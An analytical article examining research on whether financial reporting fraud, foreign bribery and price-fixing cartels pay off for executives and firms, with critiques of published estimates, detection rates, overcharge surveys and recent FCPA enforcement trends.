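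Most restatements are much less damaging than that. In the data from Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal's study of executives, share prices fell by an average of only 0.57% on the day a restatement was announced. The shareholders' gain could therefore be positive, but 3.1% is probably close to its upper limit. Managers in the model also cheat only to make the company's finance cheaper, which leaves out frauds that executives commit for their own bonuses at shareholders' expense.

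### What the executives get

Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2020), in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, compared what individual executives gained from false accounts with what they lost when the misconduct came out. They studied three groups of severe cases from 2003 to 2016, which were cases in which the SEC alleged fraud, the 100 class actions with the largest falls in share price among those that met their conditions, and 100 restatements chosen the same way. They concluded that 32.9% of the executives came out ahead even though the misconduct was discovered.

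The sample is 227 firms and 499 executives, though their abstract implies 237 cases and Accounting Today's *Study finds cooking the books can pay off, caught or not* repeated that number. The count of firms is lower because the 37 SEC "cases" are 37 executives at 27 firms, as an earlier draft with the same title, by Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), shows.

The draft gives the average benefits and costs for each executive:

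| Item | Average per executive |
|---|---|
| Bonuses and other performance pay | $0.6 million |
| Profit from selling shares and options | $1.5 million |
| Rise in the value of shares the executive kept | $8.0 million |
| **Total benefits** | **$10.1 million** |
| Later fall in the value of those shares | $18.1 million |
| Pay lost through dismissal, up to age 65 | $9.3 million |
| Less pay from a new job | −$0.8 million |
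| Fines and repaid profits | $0.1 million |
| **Total costs** | **$26.7 million** |

The average executive lost $16.6 million, and the median executive lost $1.8 million. Fines made up only half a percent of the costs, almost all of which came from falling share prices and lost jobs. Of the executives who gained overall, 93% kept their jobs, and they also lost much less on their shares than the others did.

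The SEC accused one of the executives, the finance chief of the technology company OCZ, of inflating revenue between 2010 and 2012. The share price rose from $3.69 to $10.60 and then fell to $1.16. He gained $0.1 million in performance pay, $0.8 million from selling shares and $3.8 million on paper. He then lost $7.1 million on paper, $1.0 million in pay after allowing for a new job, and $130,000 in penalties. Overall, he lost about $3.6 million. If he had sold most of his shares near the peak, he would have gained overall.

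### How many executives really came out ahead

In the 2018 draft, 129 of the 499 executives (25.9%) were winners. The percentages in the published abstract correspond to 164 of 499. The sample seems to be unchanged, so about 35 executives presumably went from losing to winning because the researchers revised their estimates of benefits and costs.

| Group | Executives | Came out ahead, 2018 draft | Came out ahead, 2020 article |
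|---|---|---|---|
| SEC cases alleging fraud | 37 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Class actions | 253 | 24.1% | 27.7% |
| Restatements | 209 | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| All | 499 | 25.9% | 32.9% |

The share of winners is highest where the evidence of fraud is weakest. Nobody had accused the executives in the restatement group of anything, because Amiram and colleagues left out restatements that had led to a lawsuit or an SEC case. They assumed that the chief executive and finance chief were responsible because the two are legally answerable for the accounts. Some of these executives had probably made honest mistakes, and their "gains" were ordinary bonuses and share sales. The class-action group also includes suits that judges dismissed, and without them its share of winners drops from 24.1% to 14.0% in the draft.

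In the published version, only three of the 37 executives (about 8%) in the group with the strongest evidence came out ahead. Because the group is so small, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 22%. An SEC case is a large part of the punishment, so executives whose frauds are exposed without one probably do better. The draft excludes executives under criminal investigation, who might go to prison, and leaving them out makes fraud look more profitable than it is.

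Many of the assumptions about benefits are generous too. Amiram and colleagues counted all performance pay as a gain from misconduct, although most executives would have earned some of it honestly. Excluding performance pay lowers the proportion of winners in the draft to 16.8%. They also assumed that executives would have sold no shares at an honest price, and counted the whole profit from the sales as a gain. Excluding paper gains on shares that executives kept lowers the proportion of winners to 14.2%, but this test is too harsh because it still counts the fall from the peak share price as a loss. It seems that most executives lose money once severe misconduct is exposed, but a substantial minority do not.

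### Whether cheating was rational for 55%

These figures cover only misconduct that was discovered. To allow for the chance of escaping, the 2018 draft compared each executive's benefits with the costs multiplied by the chance of detection. At a 25% chance, taken from an early version of the Andersen study, benefits exceeded these expected costs for 55% of the executives. The share was 78% at a 5% chance and 28% at a 95% chance. In the SEC group, it was only 22% at a 25% chance. In the published version, which uses a 31% chance, more than half would still gain. Accounting Today reported the draft's 25% assumption as a finding about the risk of detection.

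The 55% is the share of executives who would have expected to profit from cheating if they had known exactly how much they stood to gain and lose. Real executives have to guess these amounts. One who expected the average outcome would weigh a benefit of $10.1 million against a 25% chance of losing $26.7 million, which is an expected loss of $6.7 million, and would expect to gain $3.4 million. With these average amounts, cheating has a positive expected return if the chance of detection is below 38%.

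That result depends heavily on the assumption that undetected executives keep the $8.0 million of paper gains for good. But invented profits tend to reverse in later accounts, and the share price should then drift back down even if nobody is accused. An undetected executive who kept only the performance pay and the profit from share sales would gain $2.1 million, while a detected one would still lose $16.6 million. Cheating would then pay only if the chance of detection was below about 11%.

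At the Andersen estimate of a one-in-three detection rate, an executive with average gains and losses would do badly unless they sold the overpriced shares in time. At Zakolyukina's much lower rate, about 9% over three years, even the smaller gain would be worth the risk. Nobody knows which rate executives assume.

### How researchers arrived at $830 billion

The average loss of 15.6% per fraud, on which the $830 billion estimate rests, combines the reputational loss with a guess about frauds that nobody discovers. Dyck and colleagues took the loss for an exposed fraud to be 25% of the firm's value, which is two-thirds of the average 38% fall that Karpoff and colleagues measured. For undiscovered frauds they used 10.9%. With the 0.33 detection likelihood from the Andersen study, the average loss is

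0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% = 15.6%

With 10% of firms committing fraud, that comes to 1.6% of a stock market worth about $52 trillion at the end of 2021.

The calculation counts a firm's loss of reputation in every year of the fraud, although the firm loses its reputation only once. Suppose 100 firms are cheating at any time and each fraud lasts two years. About 50 frauds end each year, and if a third of them are exposed, 17 firms a year lose a quarter of their value. The published method counts that loss for a third of all 100 firms, or 33. In the data that Dyck and colleagues used, 241 frauds lasted 464 years in total, or 1.9 years each, so the yearly loss from exposed frauds should be roughly half as large as published.

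The 10.9% figure is even less reliable. It comes from *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013), which found that companies with a suspicious M-Score later had lower share returns. Dyck and colleagues interpret the yearly difference as the cost of hiding a fraud, such as buying employees' silence or making bad acquisitions to cover a loss. But Beneish and colleagues report that their score predicts returns because it predicts changes in accruals, the part of profit that is not yet cash. This suggests that investors had overpaid for profits that later faded. If so, much of the 10.9% is the correction of an inflated share price, which Karpoff and colleagues excluded from the 25%.

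Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the 10.9% may include such a correction. They also note that it could be too low, because some of the flagged companies did nothing wrong. But if half of them were honest and performed normally, the other half would each have to lose about 22% of their value in a single year from undiscovered fraud, almost as much as the reputational loss when a fraud is exposed. A more likely explanation is that companies with suspicious accounts also tend to have weaker businesses.

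A more recent LSEG article, *Analysing SP500 companies stocks with Beneish M-Score and Altman Z-Score*, found a much smaller gap. Among large companies from 2010 to 2025, likely manipulators returned 2.07 percentage points a year less. The article comes from a data vendor and covers only the largest companies, so it is weak evidence for a precise figure, but it does show how much the result depends on the sample.

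| Version of the calculation | Yearly loss per fraudulent firm | Share of market value | Amount in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15.6% | 1.6% | $830 billion |
| Exposure loss spread over 1.9 years | 11.6% | 1.2% | $620 billion |
| Same, with 2.07% for undiscovered frauds | 5.7% | 0.6% | $300 billion |
| Same, with no loss from undiscovered frauds | 4.3% | 0.4% | $230 billion |

Lawsuit records provide a rough check. The published calculation implies that exposed frauds alone cost shareholders about $440 billion of reputational loss in 2021. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* puts the total fall in value around the disclosures behind all the class actions filed that year at $326 billion in 2025 dollars. That total includes suits that judges later dismissed and the part of the fall that only corrected false figures, but it counts a single drop for each company,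 while Karpoff and colleagues added up the losses over a whole case. The corrected figure of $230 billion fits these records much better than $440 billion.

The 25% figure comes from cases that federal authorities pursued, so it is probably too high for the average exposed fraud. Adding legal penalties, which it leaves out, would raise it only to about 29%. A defensible estimate of shareholders' yearly losses is therefore a few hundred billion dollars at 2021 prices, and most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered frauds.

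### A few frauds account for most of the money

An average also hides how unevenly the sums are distributed. *Fraud Power Laws* examines 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate overstatements of profit, and measures each one relative to the company's assets. The largest 20% accounted for 92.0% of the total, so the average misstatement in that group was about 46 times as large as the average among the rest.

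They found that the sizes follow a power law, which means that above some minimum size,

Share of misstatements larger than x = C × x^(−0.65)

C is a constant, and the exponent determines how quickly large cases become rare. With an exponent of 0.65, about 22% of the misstatements above any given size are more than ten times that size. When the exponent is below 1, large cases are so common that the distribution has no finite average. The average of a sample then keeps rising as the sample grows, because a bigger sample is more likely to contain a giant case. Doubling the number of cases would typically raise the average by about 45%. Companies can misstate only a limited amount, so a true average exists, but 1,173 cases may not be enough to estimate it.

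A few large cases dominate the other figures too. In the data of Karpoff and colleagues, the average firm lost $397 million and the median firm $21 million. WorldCom's penalty made up 45% of all the fines, and a court later reduced it from $2.28 billion to $750 million. Two settlements, by Cendant and AOL Time Warner, made up 60% of everything shareholders recovered in class actions. The $2.71 of reputational loss per dollar of inflated value is calculated from the firms' combined losses, so it mostly reflects the largest cases.

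Yearly totals are just as unstable. By Cornerstone Research's count, the market value lost at disclosure was $76 billion in 2014 and a record $694 billion in 2025, and the biggest cases made up 81% of the 2025 total. The loss was $529 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends*. A study's average cost will therefore be very different depending on whether it covers a year with two or three enormous frauds.

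The average return to false accounts, for executives or owners, is a poor guide to what a typical fraud is worth. Most misstatements are small, and the people behind them probably gain and lose little, so the median describes them better. But the median doesn't help estimate the total that dishonest firms gain or lose, because that depends mainly on a few very large frauds.

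## Foreign bribery: a case where the firm itself profits

A company that wins a contract with a bribe takes money from outsiders, usually the public body that overpays or the competitor that would otherwise have done the work. Its shareholders can therefore gain without selling their shares, which is rarely true when a company falsifies its accounts. Most figures for this gain come from American authorities, which estimate a company's benefit when they decide how much it should pay.

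The main law is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), which prohibits companies under US jurisdiction from paying foreign officials to win business. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff and colleagues examined all 143 actions that the Department of Justice and the SEC brought against listed companies for foreign bribery between January 1978 and May 2013. Three of the companies lacked share-price data, so the main results cover 140.

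### The sum in full

Karpoff and colleagues describe a bribe with twelve quantities linked by five equations. They measured five, estimated two with a prediction model, and solved the equations for the other five. The figures below are averages in percent of the company's market capitalization, except for the two probabilities.

| Quantity | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the contract (X) | Measured | 3.25% |
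| Bribe (B) | Measured | 0.58% |
| Fall in share price on exposure | Measured | 5.44% |
| Direct costs (fines, investigation, monitoring) | Measured | 3.27% |
| Restatement correction | Measured | 0.78% |
| Probability that a firm bribes | Estimated | 22.9% |
| Probability that a bribing firm faces enforcement (p) | Estimated | 6.4% |
| Rise in share price when the firm wins the contract | Solved for | 3.05% |
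| Total cost to a sanctioned firm (C) | Solved for | 5.06% |
| Reputational loss | Solved for | 1.01% |
| Ex ante net present value | Solved for | 2.35% |
| Ex post net present value | Solved for | −2.39% |

Some of these costs are estimates. Only 48 of the 140 companies disclosed what their internal investigations cost, and Karpoff and colleagues estimated the cost for the other 92 from features such as company size and the size of the bribe. Investigations make up almost half of the direct costs (1.53% of market capitalization, against 1.56% for fines and settlements).

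The total cost is calculated from the fall in the share price. The model assumes that when the company won the contract, investors put the chance that it had paid a bribe at 22.9%. Exposure raises that chance to 100%, which accounts for 77.1% of 0.58%, or 0.45 points of the 5.44% fall. Nearly all the rest is the cost of the sanction, which comes to 5.06% after a small adjustment for the penalty that investors already expected.

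The expected profit at the time of the bribe is then

Ex ante NPV = X − B − pC = 3.25 − 0.58 − (0.0638 × 5.06) = 2.35

The official receives 17.8% of the benefit, the expected penalty takes another 10%, and the company keeps 72%. Bribery stops being profitable when the chance of enforcement reaches

(X − B) ÷ C = 2.67 ÷ 5.06 = 52.8%

Alternatively, the authorities could remove the profit from bribery by keeping the chance of being caught at 6.4% and raising the total cost of being caught to 8.3 times its historical level, or about 42% of the company's value. They control only the fines and the cost of outside monitors, which averaged 1.74% of company value. If the other costs stayed the same, these would have to rise 22-fold, to 38.5%.

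### The firms that authorities caught

The average sanctioned company lost 2.39% of its value on the bribery overall, but all of this loss comes from 13 of the 140 companies, which also faced charges of financial fraud.

| Average, % of market capitalization | 127 firms without fraud charges | 13 firms with fraud charges |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the contract | 3.15 | 4.25 |
| Bribe | 0.36 | 2.75 |
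| Total cost of the sanction | 2.37 | 31.40 |
| of which reputational loss | −0.81 | 18.79 |
| Ex ante net present value | 2.64 | −0.50 |
| Ex post net present value | +0.42 | −29.89 |

The 127 companies without fraud charges still made a small profit from bribery, on average, after paying the penalties. Bribery would have been profitable on average even if every bribing firm had been sanctioned, so this group has no break-even probability of enforcement. Their reputational loss is negative, which would mean that exposure improved their reputation, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Customers and lenders apparently don't expect a company that bribes foreign officials to cheat them too.

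The result for the 127 firms is relevant only to a company that knows it will avoid fraud charges. Karpoff and colleagues found that the fraud in the 13 cases was almost unrelated to the bribery, so a company with otherwise honest accounts might reasonably expect to avoid such charges. But a company has to hide a bribe somewhere, and 110 of the 143 actions included charges of keeping inaccurate books. A company that cannot rule out worse problems in its accounts should expect a result closer to the overall average, since about one sanctioned firm in eleven faced fraud charges.

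### Most bribes were small

The cases vary so much that the 2.35% average is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The median benefit was 0.08% of market capitalization, the median bribe was 0.03%, and the median ex ante profit was −0.01%. The average depends on a minority of companies for which one contract was enormous relative to their size. Page Airways, worth $7.2 million, allegedly paid $2.5 million in bribes for aircraft orders worth $60 million.

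An average of percentages gives Page Airways as much weight as Siemens, the German engineering group, which paid $1.79 billion in bribes. The results are quite different in dollars. The average benefit in the enforcement documents was $29.2 million. Karpoff and colleagues multiply each company's benefit by its ratio of market value to book value, which averaged 1.78, and this raises the average benefit to roughly $52 million. Subtracting the average bribe of $23.4 million and 6.4% of the average fines and settlements of $93.5 million leaves about $23 million, less than 0.1% of the average company's value of $25.6 billion.

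The multiplication is also debatable, because a high ratio of market value to book value mostly reflects the growth that investors expect, and a single corrupt contract may bring no growth. Without the multiplication, the average benefit exceeds the average bribe by less than $6 million, and the expected fines cancel that out. This result depends heavily on Siemens and two other companies, which paid about three-quarters of the bribe money in the sample, but it does show that the profit was large mainly for small companies pursuing a contract that was large for them.

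Karpoff and colleagues checked their estimate of the benefit against share prices. For the 62 companies where they could find the day the contract became public, shares rose by an average of 3.34%, close to the 3.05% that the equations imply. The medians weaken this evidence. The median rise was 2.23%, or about $120 million for a company worth $5.4 billion, the median in the full sample. The median benefit in the enforcement documents was $2.9 million. Contracts that reach the news are larger than most, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Either regulators could document only a small part of the benefit, or investors were reacting to much more than the bribe had bought.

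### Six percent of bribing firms, not six percent a year

The 6.4% covers the whole period from 1975 to 2010, because Karpoff and colleagues counted companies rather than years. Their own summary wrongly describes it as an annual chance.

They began with 6,857 companies that had foreign sales, 108 of which faced enforcement. A logistic model, like those that predict misreporting, gave each company a yearly score based on features such as its size, its industry and the corruption in the countries where it sold. Karpoff and colleagues classified a company as bribing if its score stayed above a cut-off for five years in a row, because the average bribery scheme in the enforcement cases lasted about five years. The model flagged 1,567 companies, including 100 of the 108. The two probabilities follow directly:

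Prevalence = 1,567 ÷ 6,857 = 22.9%

Sanction probability = 100 ÷ 1,567 = 6.4%

If the risk were spread evenly over a five-year scheme, 6.4% would be about 1.3% a year. The 22.9% also covers many years: it is the share of companies that ran a bribery scheme at least once in 36 years. If each flagged company had bribed for just five years, about 8% of companies would have been bribing in an average year. The 10% for securities fraud is also a yearly average, so it should be compared with the 8% rather than the 22.9%.

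The 22.9% has the same weakness as other counts from prediction models: nobody knows how many of the flagged companies are innocent. To choose the cut-off, Karpoff and colleagues provisionally treated every company without an enforcement action as innocent, and weighted flagging one of them the same as missing a known briber. They then counted all 1,467 flagged companies without an enforcement action as undetected bribers. The method would have produced 22.9% even if no company outside the 108 had ever paid a bribe.

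Karpoff and colleagues tested other weights, and the prevalence changed a lot. The profit in the last two rows below comes from applying their equations to their probabilities.

| How the cut-off was set | Firms that bribed | Sanction probability | Ex ante profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enough to flag all 108 known cases | 54.0% | 2.9% | 2.52% |
| Equal weights (the published estimate) | 22.9% | 6.4% | 2.35% |
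| A false alarm counts twice as much as a miss | 18.3% | 7.5% | 2.29% |
| A false alarm counts four times as much | 4.3% | 20.6% | 1.66% |

They also applied the model to 45 new enforcement cases from 2013 to 2016, and it flagged 43 of them. The model can therefore identify the kind of company that the authorities pursue. But this test doesn't measure false alarms, and a rule that flagged every large multinational might do nearly as well. More than half of the 143 actions were against companies in the largest tenth by market value, either because large companies bribe more or because prosecutors prefer to pursue them.

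Better evidence that bribery was once common comes from the years before the Act. In the mid-1970s the SEC proposed an amnesty for companies that investigated themselves and disclosed questionable payments. More than 400 companies, including 100 of the Fortune 500, admitted to over $300 million in such payments. Because this count comes from admissions, it doesn't depend on an estimated cut-off. But American law did not yet specifically forbid foreign bribes, so the count is a poor guide to what companies did afterwards.

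The profit estimate is much less sensitive to these problems than the prevalence estimate. Even if the chance of a sanction were one in three, which is the likelihood of detection in the Andersen study, the average expected profit would be about 1% of market capitalization. The difference between exposure and punishment also matters less for bribery than for false accounts, because a bribing company loses little from exposure unless the authorities act.

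### Bribes around the world

Cheung and colleagues estimated the benefit from share prices rather than from regulators' figures. They collected data on 195 bribes that 131 listed companies had reportedly paid in 60 countries, and measured how each company's share price moved when it won the contract, before the bribe became public. The British arms company BAE Systems, for example, reportedly paid $179 million to an adviser to South Africa's defence minister. Around three announcements about the fighter jet contract, BAE's market value rose by $1,484 million more than overall market movements would predict, or $8.30 for each dollar of bribe.

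BAE was not typical. The average bribe brought a net gain of $122 million, but the median company lost $4 million, because its shares barely moved and it had still paid the bribe. Cheung and colleagues call this median loss the value "conditional on getting caught" because every company in the sample was eventually exposed, but they did not subtract fines or the later fall in the share price. Subtracting the percentage fall in the share price on exposure from the percentage rise on winning the contract gives a median of −1.1%.

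The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both find a high average return and a median of about zero, and the companies with the largest contracts made most of the money.

Across the 195 cases, each extra dollar of bribe goes with an extra $6 to $9 of company value. This estimate is the slope of a line through the cases, so it means that companies that paid larger bribes won more valuable business. A company that doubled its bribe for the same contract would not necessarily gain anything. The slope roughly halves when Cheung and colleagues use only the formal award of the contract and leave out rumours and later approvals.

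The first version of *How much do firms pay as bribes*, by Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2012), covered 166 cases and reported an average of $11 of value per dollar of bribe. The equivalent ratio in the American data is 5.6 (3.25% divided by 0.58%). The difference is more likely to come from the samples and the ways of measuring the benefit than from penalties. Karpoff and colleagues attribute part of it to their allowance for penalties, but this cannot be right because their 3.25% is the benefit before any penalty.

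Cheung and colleagues suggest that the poor median result may reflect managers' interests. A manager who wins a large contract runs a larger company and may earn more, even if shareholders gain nothing. The manager takes a personal risk, but historically a small one. In the cases Karpoff and colleagues studied, American courts sent only 31 people to prison, for an average of 15.3 months. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that companies bribe for profit, which fits the small companies with large contracts, but neither study shows much profit for the typical large company.

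### The British law of 2010

Both studies look only at companies that somebody exposed. Zeume's *Bribes and Firm Value* avoids this by measuring how share prices reacted when Britain passed the Bribery Act in 2010, which raised the expected penalties for all British companies. As Cheung and colleagues summarise it, a company with six subsidiaries in Britain and one in Russia lost 0.73% more of its value, or about $12.9 million, than a company with all seven in Britain.

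If complying with the law cost nothing, a company could lose no more than it expected to earn from bribes, because it could avoid the new penalties by giving up bribery. The 0.73% would then be a lower limit on the value of being free to pay bribes. But compliance is expensive for honest companies too. Karpoff and colleagues cite an estimate that Walmart spent $520,000 per working day on complying with the American law. Investors may also have expected British companies to leave some corrupt markets, giving up honest business there as well. The result is good evidence that investors thought the law would cost companies money, but not of how much of that money would have come from bribes.

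Studies of the American law have reached different results. Karpoff and colleagues cite Graham (1984), which found that the law had no effect on American companies' market shares abroad, and Hines (1995), which found that it reduced their foreign investment.

### Whether an honest bidder would have lost

The 2.35% equals the forgone return only if the company was certain to win with a bribe and certain to lose without one. Karpoff and colleagues have no data on either probability, and they say they do not measure the overall value of deciding to bribe. Cheung and colleagues assume that a company that bribes always gets the contract, and call exceptions extremely rare. Their sample could hardly include such exceptions, because it was limited to cases with a public contract award.

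Suppose that a company pays only if it wins. This is fairly realistic, because in 57% of the cases where Cheung and colleagues could date the payments, the whole bribe came after the award. With the American averages, the forgone return is

(chance of winning with a bribe × 2.35%) − (chance of winning honestly × 3.25%)

| Chance with a bribe | Chance without | Forgone return, % of market capitalization |
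|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.35 |
| 60% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.1 |

A company gives up no return by refusing to bribe if its chance of winning the contract is still at least 72% of what it would be with a bribe. A company with the best product may well give up nothing, but an ordinary bidder whose competitors all pay bribes could give up most of the 2.35%.

There is little evidence on which situation is more common. In a 2011 Dow Jones survey that Cheung and colleagues cite, over 40% of companies claimed to have lost business to competitors that paid bribes, but losing bidders have an obvious reason to believe this. Cheung and colleagues also identified 22 companies that reached the final shortlist and lost to a briber. Among the eight with share-price data, the median fall when they lost was 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Eight companies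 are too few to be conclusive, but such a small fall would be surprising if bribes often took valuable contracts from bidders that investors expected to win.

Studying only exposed bribes probably overstates the average return. American authorities say they concentrate on long-running and pervasive schemes, which are likely to involve more money than the average bribe. The data mostly omit companies that paid and then lost the contract, as well as small favours such as lower customs duties, which companies do not announce. In their worldwide study, Cheung and colleagues kept only the 195 of 737 cases that had a dated contract, a known bribe and share-price data.

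There could be a bias in the other direction if clever companies both hide their bribes better and profit more from them. This is less worrying than for accounting fraud, because often nobody was investigating the company. In 32% of the worldwide cases, the bribe surfaced while investigators were looking into the official, typically after a change of government, which the company has little control over. Another 19% came out during unrelated inquiries, and whistleblowers exposed 7%.

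### American enforcement since the 2025 pause

In February 2025 the Trump administration paused enforcement of the FCPA. The Department of Justice resumed work four months later under guidelines issued in June (Gibson Dunn, *2025 Year-End FCPA Update*, 2026). It now favours cases with some link to its current priorities, such as drug cartels, national security and critical infrastructure (Anderson, Meshulam and Ullal, *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement*).

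WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, two of them against companies, the lowest level since the law firm began counting in 2010. From 2017 to 2020, the department averaged more than 40 actions a year and the SEC averaged 14. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) counts just one company case for 2025, probably because it covers only resolved cases and the action against the voting-technology company Smartmatic was a new indictment. Neither company count includes the insurer Liberty Mutual, which the department declined to prosecute.

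The SEC brought no foreign-bribery cases in 2025, the first such year since 1999 (Jaeger, *Compliance Week*), and none in 2026 by mid-July (Arnold & Porter, *Global Anti-Corruption Insights*, 2026). The Justice Department's foreign-bribery unit had only about a dozen prosecutors at the start of 2026 (Mondaq, *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA*). Three more announced in June that they were leaving, and the department advertised for replacements the same month.

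A few cases against companies continue. In July 2026 the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had customs brokers bribe Mexican border officials to accept contaminated shipments, according to Law360's *Scoular Agrees To $10M Deal Resolving Mexico Bribe Case*. Other cases have become much weaker. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* describes the case against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, whom prosecutors had accused of a bribery scheme worth about $265 million. In May 2026 the Justice Department asked a judge to drop the criminal charges, and Adani and a fellow executive settled a related SEC case for $18 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

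The break-even chance of 52.8% does not depend on how many cases the authorities bring, so none of this changes it. What changes is p. In the busy years from 2004 to May 2013, the authorities brought about 11 actions a year against listed companies, compared with two company cases in 2025. Suppose p falls by a similar proportion, to a fifth of its old level:

| | Historical average | Enforcement at a fifth of that |
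|---|---|---|
| Sanction probability | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Expected penalty, % of market capitalization | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Ex ante profit, % of market capitalization | 2.35 | 2.61 |
| Rise in total costs needed to remove the profit | 8.3-fold | 41-fold |

The expected profit rises by only about a tenth, because the expected penalty was already small. Even if the United States stopped enforcing the law, the profit could not exceed 2.67%. The 6.4% is also an average over several decades, and the median year from 1978 to 2006 had one enforcement action. Two cases a year is low compared with the 2010s but ordinary for most of the law's history.

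The true risk is probably higher than the 2025 count suggests, because a bribery scheme lasts about five years on average and a case can outlast several administrations. In October 2026 a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty over bribes for which the company had settled in 2012, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which targets officials who demand bribes. Such cases may draw attention to the companies that dealt with the official, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026).

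Other countries have not replaced American enforcement. From 1999 to 2015, the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, together imposed criminal sanctions for foreign bribery on only 39 companies and other organisations. In May 2026 the British defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, in Britain's first settlement of this type since 2021. Germany has proposed quadrupling its maximum corporate fine to €40 million, still far less than the 38.5% of market capitalization needed to remove the average profit.

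Weaker enforcement affects an honest company mostly by changing what its competitors do. If a bribe gives a 60% chance of winning, the lower expected penalty adds about 0.15 points to the return the company gives up by not bribing. But if more competitors start paying bribes, and the honest company's chance of winning drops from 30% to 10%, that forgone return rises by 0.65 points.

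## Price fixing: hidden overcharges and how long cartels last

A cartel collects extra money on every sale for as long as it lasts, whereas a bribe usually wins one contract. Cartel members agree on prices, share out customers or decide in advance who will win a tender. The extra money goes straight from buyers to sellers. Owners don't need to sell their shares before the scheme is discovered to profit from it, and no official takes a cut, so price fixing is the clearest case of an offence that pays the firm itself.

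Suppose a product costs $90 to make and sells for $100 in a competitive market with 1,000 buyers. The producers secretly agree to charge $120, and 150 buyers stop buying. The other 850 together overpay by $17,000. The firms lose their $10 margin on the 150 missing sales, so their profit rises by $15,500. The 150 who stop buying lose roughly another $1,500, if the most they would have paid was spread evenly between $100 and $120. Customers are therefore $18,500 worse off, which is $3,000 more than the cartel gains.

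### Estimating the price without a cartel

The overcharge is the usual measure of what a cartel gains:

Overcharge = (cartel price − competitive price) ÷ competitive price

Nobody can observe the competitive price while a cartel is running, so economists infer it from prices before or after the cartel, prices in a similar market, production costs or a statistical model. Boyer and Kotchoni (2015), in *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?*, re-analysed a database of 1,119 cartel episodes collected by the economist John Connor. Prices before the cartel were the benchmark for 27% of the estimates, prices afterwards for 13%, comparable markets for 14% and statistical models for 14%.

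These benchmarks can all mislead. If raw materials became more expensive just as the cartel formed, a comparison with earlier prices counts the whole price increase as overcharge. If the members keep prices high after the cartel ends, a comparison with later prices understates the overcharge. Production cost is a particularly risky benchmark, because firms in competitive markets also earn a margin. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, would sell for $120 under competition and sells for $132 under the cartel. The true overcharge is 10%, but a researcher who treats cost as the competitive price gets 32%. Boyer and Kotchoni found that 51 of the 280 estimates in one of Connor's tables came from converting a measure of the margin over cost.

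### How much cartels overcharge

Connor and Lande's *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices?* compiles two sets of overcharge estimates, one of them from every final American antitrust verdict in which a neutral fact-finder reported an overcharge. Connor's *Cartel overcharges* (2014) extends the survey to more than 700 studies and court decisions. *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* (Padilla, Andreu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of Connor's latest edition and of a study for the European Commission that removed less credible estimates.

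| Survey | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Connor and Lande, main set | 25% | 49% |
| Connor and Lande, US verdicts | 22% | 31% |
| Connor, 2,041 estimates | 23% | at least 49% |
| Connor's latest edition, 709 cartels | 25% | – |
| Same, cartels of 2000–2019 | 21% | – |
| Study for the European Commission | 18% | – |
| Boyer and Kotchoni, raw data | 23% | 45.5% |
| Boyer and Kotchoni, corrected | 16.0% | 15.5% |

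The medians are fairly close together, while the means differ by a factor of three. A few extreme estimates, as high as 1,800%, account for much of the raw mean. Among cartels with any overcharge, excluding the top 5% of estimates lowers the mean from 49% to 32%.

Boyer and Kotchoni tried to remove the influence of the estimation method and the type of publication on overcharge estimates. They fitted a model to the logarithm of the overcharge, using only estimates up to 49% and a standard adjustment for excluding the higher ones. They then predicted each cartel's overcharge from features such as its duration, region and period.

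Boyer and Kotchoni's 16% is a reasonable estimate for a typical cartel, but calling 15.5% the average would be wrong. About 23% of the estimates lie above 49%, and some of those cartels probably did charge that much. Predicting the logarithm of the overcharge and converting it back also gives a typical value, which is lower than the average when a few cartels charge far more than the rest. That may be why the corrected mean and median are almost equal. The adjustment for the missing top end also needs a variable that affects whether an estimate falls below the cut-off but doesn't affect the overcharge itself, and they acknowledge that they had none.

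Several of the researchers have a stake in the dispute. Lande is a director of the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for higher fines. Padilla and colleagues are consultants who appear as expert witnesses in cartel cases, and they argue that courts should take small overcharges seriously. Their argument has some support. In the study for the Commission, 23% of cartels charged less than 10% extra and 7% had no measurable overcharge. A modest overcharge can make sense for a cartel because a higher price makes it more tempting for a member to undercut the others. An overcharge of 20% is a fair middle value for a typical cartel.

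### What the life spans of caught cartels reveal

Most estimates of cartel detection start from how long discovered cartels lasted. If a cartel has the same chance h of ending each year, its average life is 1/h years. The 224 American cartels that Harrington and Wei studied, all formed between 1960 and 1985, lasted 5.8 years on average, which implies that h is about 17%.

Bryant and Eckard applied this reasoning to 184 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 1988 to get their 13% to 17%. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, estimated 12.9% to 13.3% from cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969. For Spain, García-Verdugo and colleagues estimated 10.7%. The similar results are some evidence that discovered cartels last about as long in different places, but they don't make the figures more reliable as detection rates, because all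 three studies have the same weaknesses.

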